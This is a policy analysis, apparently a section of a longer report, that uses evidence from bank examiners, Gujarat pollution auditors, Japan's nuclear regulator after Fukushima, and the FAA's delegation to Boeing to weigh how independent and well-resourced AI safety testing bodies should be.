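A state-chartered American bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A 1994 law meant to reduce duplicate inspections has them take turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners judged the same bank under the same rules from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule determined which supervisor came next, a bank in trouble couldn't choose the more lenient one.

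Examiners score each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners made the rest. The first federal examination of 100 banks resulted in about seven more downgrades than upgrades, while the state examination that followed resulted in about five more upgrades than downgrades. Federal and state examiners disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where they have the most room for judgement.

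Under federal supervision, banks also reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before the federal examiners arrived. Lending growth didn't change, so the tougher examiners don't seem to have reduced credit to local businesses, at least in the short run.

What happened to the banks later suggests that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. The gap between federal and state scores was wider in states where more banks failed, and in states where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the financial crisis. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider than usual was 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues admit that these patterns don't prove leniency caused the failures.

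They found no evidence that the revolving door explained the leniency. Local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor they examined, which suggests state officials hesitated to punish a bank when jobs in their area were at risk. State departments with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient.

The concern about jobs is the closest parallel to a safety body inside a department for growth. A state examiner can go easy on a bank simply because she cares about the local economy, which most people would consider a virtue, even without a bribe, a job offer or a friend at the bank. State examiners were most lenient when the economy was weak, which is when careful supervision mattered most. A tester in a growth ministry might similarly become less strict when the government most needed a developer's investment.

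State and federal supervisors differed in budgets and training as well as in concern for local jobs, so the study can't show how much stricter state examiners would have been if they had stopped worrying about unemployment. State officials also objected to who had carried out the study. CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, sent the economists comments on an earlier draft. In a press report on the website *Sumit Agarwal*, a critic named Haraf complained of "a bias there" because two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system. The worry is reasonable, but the scores came from examiners who had no part in the study. The published *Inconsistent Regulators* states in its abstract only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, which is slightly more cautious than the draft.

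The study also bears on whether to divide AI oversight between two bodies. Before the rotation began, many banks faced both supervisors every year. Once the supervisors started to alternate, the tougher one came half as often, and the banks' scores improved and they reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. If two AI safety bodies shared the work, it would be better for both to test each model than to alternate between models.

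Strict supervision doesn't have to slow an industry down. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) examines what happened when the United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised savings banks. Stricter supervisors took over its banks, which then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average. The result should reassure ministers who fear that independent testers will hold back economic growth, although it comes from banks and may not apply to companies racing to release new AI models.

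### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution have to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do in most industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly selected half for a new system with four features:

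- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

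Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to take accurate readings, but had less reason to report them when the factory was their customer. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), which was less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

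The old system already had safeguards like those people now suggest for AI testing. An auditor could inspect the same factory for no more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could ban anyone who submitted inaccurate reports. These rules did little good while the factory chose and paid the auditor. Rotating AI testers among developers might therefore help less than it seems if developers can still influence who tests them.

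Duflo and colleagues introduced the new features together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests paying for accuracy helped. A government that copied only the random draw might get a much smaller improvement.

The experiment is most relevant to American proposals for private AI auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have developers hire their own licensed auditors, much as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Garcia and Siegel Singh's proposed clearinghouse would have the first two features of the new system, and could add the third by having another auditor repeat some of the tests.

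The UK and US institutes fall between the two systems. Their income doesn't depend on pleasing a customer, but a developer that can withhold its model has some of the power that a factory had when it could hire a different auditor.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. NISA was also close to the companies it regulated.

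Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission to investigate the Fukushima disaster. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture". Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports that the commission found long-standing collusion had created the conditions for an avoidable disaster.

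The commission's report, NAIIC (2012), gives examples. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulators didn't make TEPCO prepare for one. Regulators had also told nuclear companies that they needn't plan for a long power cut, then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

NISA was close to the industry, yet the commission found that its staff lacked the knowledge to ensure that nuclear plants were safe, and blamed the capture partly on this ignorance. Officials often moved between NISA and other jobs in the ministry, so many didn't stay long enough to become specialists. When they didn't understand a technical question, they depended on the companies for an answer. A tester who knows less than the developer's engineers may come to depend on them in the same way, even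 if she has no wish to please them.

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. Parliament has to approve the authority's five commissioners, who serve fixed terms and by law exercise their powers independently. Senior staff who had come from ministries that promoted nuclear power were generally not supposed to go back. The reform therefore increased all three kinds of insulation. It also gave the regulator more power to make existing reactors meet new standards, so it is difficult to say which change did the most good.

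The new authority has used its independence. It introduced tougher standards in July 2013, and no reactor operated in Japan between September 2013 and August 2015, when the first one restarted under the new rules. In November 2024 it turned down a restart for the first time, refusing a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. NISA would have found such a decision much harder, since it worked for a ministry that wanted the reactors running.

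The authority did not gain expertise simply by becoming independent. It inherited much of NISA's staff, and in 2014 it absorbed a separate government organisation of technical specialists to strengthen its knowledge. In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised its independence and openness but said it needed to attract more skilled staff and improve its inspections. The reform also delayed the supply of electricity from Japan's reactors, although some of that delay was needed to check them properly.

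The authority lost some of the easy contact NISA had with the companies, but it kept its access to their plants because the law already required them to admit inspectors. It publishes records of its staff's meetings with the companies so that outsiders can see what they discussed. An AI safety body could do something similar, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Its meetings would be somewhat less frank, since an engineer might say less with someone taking notes.

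Legal independence has not ended disputes about the judgement of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. In February 2023, its commissioners voted four to one for new safety rules to fit the government's plan to let reactors operate for longer. The dissenting commissioner objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. The majority may have reached its own view, but either way, fixed terms let the dissenter disagree in public and keep his job.

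### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the manufacturer pays their salaries, which saves the FAA the expense. But the manufacturer's managers can also affect their careers. These employees are closer to the manufacturer than any tester at the UK or US institute is to an AI developer.

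Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful late in the design, but the FAA officials who decided what to tell pilots didn't know this. At Boeing's request, they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

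In an investigation published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about problems and failed to report them to the agency. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new system might attract more scrutiny. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

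Boeing engineers acting for the FAA learned about the aircraft by working close to it, but their knowledge didn't help the regulator when they kept it to themselves. A bank examiner takes what she learns back to her own office, whereas these engineers remained among Boeing colleagues and had to decide whether to tell an outside agency something that might delay the company's aircraft.

The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for example over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart. A regulator can therefore have experts who are independent of a company and still overrule them.

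Flying became much safer during the decades of delegation to manufacturers before the crashes, so two crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system when it changed the law in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over who could represent it and allowed fines for managers who interfered. An AI safety body that relied on a developer's own safety team would have even more reason to insist on such protections, because company engineers in aviation at least have detailed safety standards that specify what they should check.

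A third party would employ the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, so their position would differ somewhat from that of Boeing's representatives. The resemblance would be much closer if the developer paid them, chose them and could end their contracts. Paying them from a central fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would make them more like the new auditors in Gujarat.

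### Which findings apply to AI

These overseers could generally inspect companies without their consent. A bank couldn't turn its examiner away, and a factory in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. If audits had been voluntary, factories assigned an honest auditor could have declined, and the dirtiest would have had the most reason to. The experiment therefore shows what independence from companies can achieve when the law requires inspection. If an equally independent safety body relied on consent, its tests might be more honest, but companies might allow fewer of them.

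A refusal can be useful evidence if people know about it. If clean factories had volunteered for honest audits, the regulator could have looked more closely at those that didn't. The UK institute could do something similar by publishing a list of the models it asked to test but did not receive. It would need to be careful about the reason for each refusal, since the White House may have prevented a company from sharing its model.

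There are also too few AI developers to measure the effects of closeness as economists did in banking, where Gopalan and colleagues had more than 300,000 quarterly observations. If a change in oversight raised the risk of a disaster at an AI company by as much as an office closure raised the risk of a bank failing, five companies would have one extra disaster between them every 100 to 170 years. Governments couldn't learn from that record in time, so they would have to judge from how overseers behave in other industries.

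Safety bodies also have more reason to avoid offending any one developer, because there are so few. A bank supervisor that falls out with one bank still has hundreds of others to examine, but a safety body that loses one developer's cooperation may lose access to a large share of the most advanced models. None of these overseers needed a foreign government's permission either, so their experience is no guide to Britain's dealings with Washington.

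Mature standards also helped. A pollution auditor measures a factory against a legal limit, and a second reading can expose a false one. There is no agreed limit for how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release, so a second team of AI testers could catch a missed flaw more easily than a lenient conclusion. If the UK institute had repeated tests at Gujarat's rate of one in five, it would have retested six of the 30 models it assessed between 2023 and 2025. That would take staff away from new models, but checking the institute's work seems worth it.

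| Finding | What made it possible | Does it apply to AI safety bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors near a bank restrain its risks | A right to inspect, and power to demand changes | Probably, as far as learning about the company goes; less so for restraining it |
| Concern for the local economy makes examiners lenient | Supervisors answerable to the place where the bank operates | Probably, and more in the US, where most leading developers are based |
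| Auditors are more honest when factories don't choose or pay them | Compulsory audits and a clear legal limit | Yes for compulsory audits; uncertain for voluntary testing |
| A regulator inside a ministry that promotes an industry can lack expertise | Frequent job changes and reliance on companies | Yes as a warning, but the UK institute has hired specialists |
| A company's employees may not tell the regulator what they know | The company's control over their careers | Yes, and the lack of mature AI standards makes it more serious |

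The finding about local economies probably applies to AI because it doesn't depend on legal powers. A tester who worries about jobs or investment can soften a voluntary report as easily as a compulsory one. There is much weaker evidence that separating a regulator from the promotion of its industry reduces its expertise. NISA had little expertise while it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its successor also struggled to find skilled staff, but it had to start with many of NISA's staff.

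The bank-office studies offer the best support for keeping overseers close to an industry, because they show that distance can do harm. A safety body could act on that finding by sending testers to work at a developer for a few weeks before a launch. The safety body's own managers would choose the testers, pay them and receive their reports. The developer would still have to consent, unless a law gave testers the right of entry that bank examiners already have.
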